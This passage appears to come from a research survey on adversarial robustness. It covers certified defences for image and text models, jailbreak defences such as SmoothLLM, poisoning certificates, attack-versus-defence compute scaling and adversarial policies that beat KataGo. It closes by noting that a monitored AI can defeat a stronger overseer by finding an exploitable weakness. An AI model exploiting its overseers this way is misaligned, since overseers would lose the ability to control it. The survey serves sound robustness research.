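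Later methods lose less accuracy. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reported the best ImageNet certificates up to that time. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7 per cent at a radius of 1.5, at least 2.1 points better than the methods used for comparison, and up to 72.3 per cent on unaltered photos. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images in ten categories, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 84.5 per cent at a radius of 0.25 and 40.5 per cent at a radius of 1. It is hard to name one best method because the test conditions differ.

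Hu and colleagues provide a guarantee without sampling by building a network whose output can never change by more than its input does. If the correct label's score is 0.8 above the point where the answer would flip, no change smaller than 0.8 can flip it. This limit is hard to keep tight through many layers. If each of 32 layers could stretch a change by 10 per cent, the combined limit would be 21 times looser and the certified radius 21 times smaller. They therefore design the layers not to stretch changes at all. With two billion parameters, the network reaches 22.4 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1, up from 14.2 for an earlier network of this type. Absolute certificates still give much lower certified accuracy than smoothing, which reached 37 per cent in 2019.

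A radius of about 1 also leaves out many changes that a person would hardly notice. If shifting a photo sideways by one pixel alters each of its 50,000 pixels by 10 steps, the size of the change is 8.8, more than seven times the certified radius of 1.16. The certificate gives no protection against this shift, even if the attacker is unskilled. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, observes that an attacker needs only one route that the defence does not cover.

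### Certificates for text

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that smoothing is harder to apply to language models because nobody can add a little Gaussian noise to a word. Text certificates therefore cover other kinds of changes. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), for example, certifies a model's answers against changes such as synonym swaps, but not against an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

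A guarantee can also depend on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM, a defence against prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the model's responses. Its original proof assumes that an attack always stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) more realistically replaces "always" with a probability. An attacker can still break this assumption by finding a prompt that better withstands the changes, whereas the assumptions behind the image certificates hold for any attack inside the radius.

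Other certificates cover attackers who can corrupt a limited amount of training data. The defender splits the data into, say, 100 separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote of their outputs. If the vote is 70 to 30, an attacker who corrupts 19 examples can change at most 19 votes, so the result is still at least 51 to 49. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind to models that write text and call tools.

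### What more computing power buys

Without a certificate, the practical question is how much computation an attack takes compared with the defence. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured both for models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most tasks had two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam. The main attack added ten word fragments to the end of a text and improved them step by step.

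Model size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a model with 12 billion parameters less than 20 per cent of the time, but on spam it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Adversarial training worked much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20 per cent.

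The attacker still had the advantage at every model size that Howe and colleagues studied. When the defender doubled the compute it used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore its previous success rate by less than doubling its own. If the attacker's compute grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, a defender that used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues.

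*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives some support to this. It measures how much computing a defender needs to reduce the success rate of the same type of attack to 10 per cent. By its estimates, defending a model ten times larger takes only about 2.2 times as much computing on film reviews (plausible range 1.4 to 3.5) and about 2.5 times as much on a password-comparison task. The defence therefore takes up a smaller share of a larger model's total computing. But when the defender trained against random text instead of the stronger attack, no model of any size reached the target.

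Training also failed to carry over when the attacker moved the added text. Howe and colleagues trained models against text added at the end, and none could reliably resist text added at the beginning. Similarly, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds that larger models greatly increase the effort needed for laborious, step-by-step attacks but give little protection against easy, ready-made prompts. An attacker can also avoid much of the extra effort by developing an attack on a small model and then using it on a large one.

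### Extra time to reason

A defender can also use more computing power when the attack arrives, by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased, with important exceptions. The models had no special training against these attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so it supplements adversarial training more than it replaces it.

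Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer, but that the effect reverses if the attacker can read the reasoning. Each extra step is another chance to reveal something the attacker wants. If that chance is 0.1 per cent per step, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000.

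### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

An attacker can beat a defender that is much more skilled overall, as research on the board game Go has shown. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than the best humans. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that human amateurs beat easily but that defeated KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the opponent won 72 per cent of the time.

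Wang and colleagues trained the opponent only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, so it learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses instead of learning to play well. Their first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. After they blocked that attack, further training produced another. The opponent lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend its ring until it is too late to save it. Strong human players have since learned to carry out this attack without a computer's help.

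*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs. The first was the work of KataGo's developers, who had added examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo over nine rounds, each with a new attacker and then a new defence. For the third, they built a separate program with a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

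| Program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72 |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on examples | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42 |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78 |

After each round of repairs, the new defence usually beat all the earlier attackers, which it had trained on, but a new attacker then found another version of the ring. RAND's staff had the same experience with their rules for steering missiles. The repairs also made some attacks less effective. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when the program examined 4,096.

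The newest network in these tests is from May 2024. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Go champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can still beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Without a controlled test, his remark is only weak evidence that the flaw remains.

The ring attackers win without a head start, but in normal play the programs are still ahead of the best humans. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, but with a two-stone head start in the deciding game. Shin also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds (信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026).

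### Why one number cannot describe capability

The Go results cannot fit on a single scale of skill, because an opponent that wins 97 per cent of its games against KataGo loses to amateurs. By the Elo formula from the oversight games, that opponent should be rated about 600 points above KataGo. If KataGo beats an amateur 99 per cent of the time, it should be about 800 points above the amateur. The opponent would then be about 1,400 points above the amateur and should win more than 99.9 per cent of their games.

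Scoring attack and defence separately, as Engels and colleagues do, does not solve the problem. KataGo's defence score would have to be higher than the amateurs' score, because a human professional beats amateurs but loses to KataGo. It would also have to be lower, because the ring attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

General capability can still predict the average result. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to trick another into giving harmful answers. More capable models were better attackers, and the success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Unlike the Go attackers, however, these models imitated human testers and did not train for long against one fixed target.

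An overseer can have a much higher rating than the system it monitors and still lose to it every time if the system finds an exploitable weakness in the overseer.
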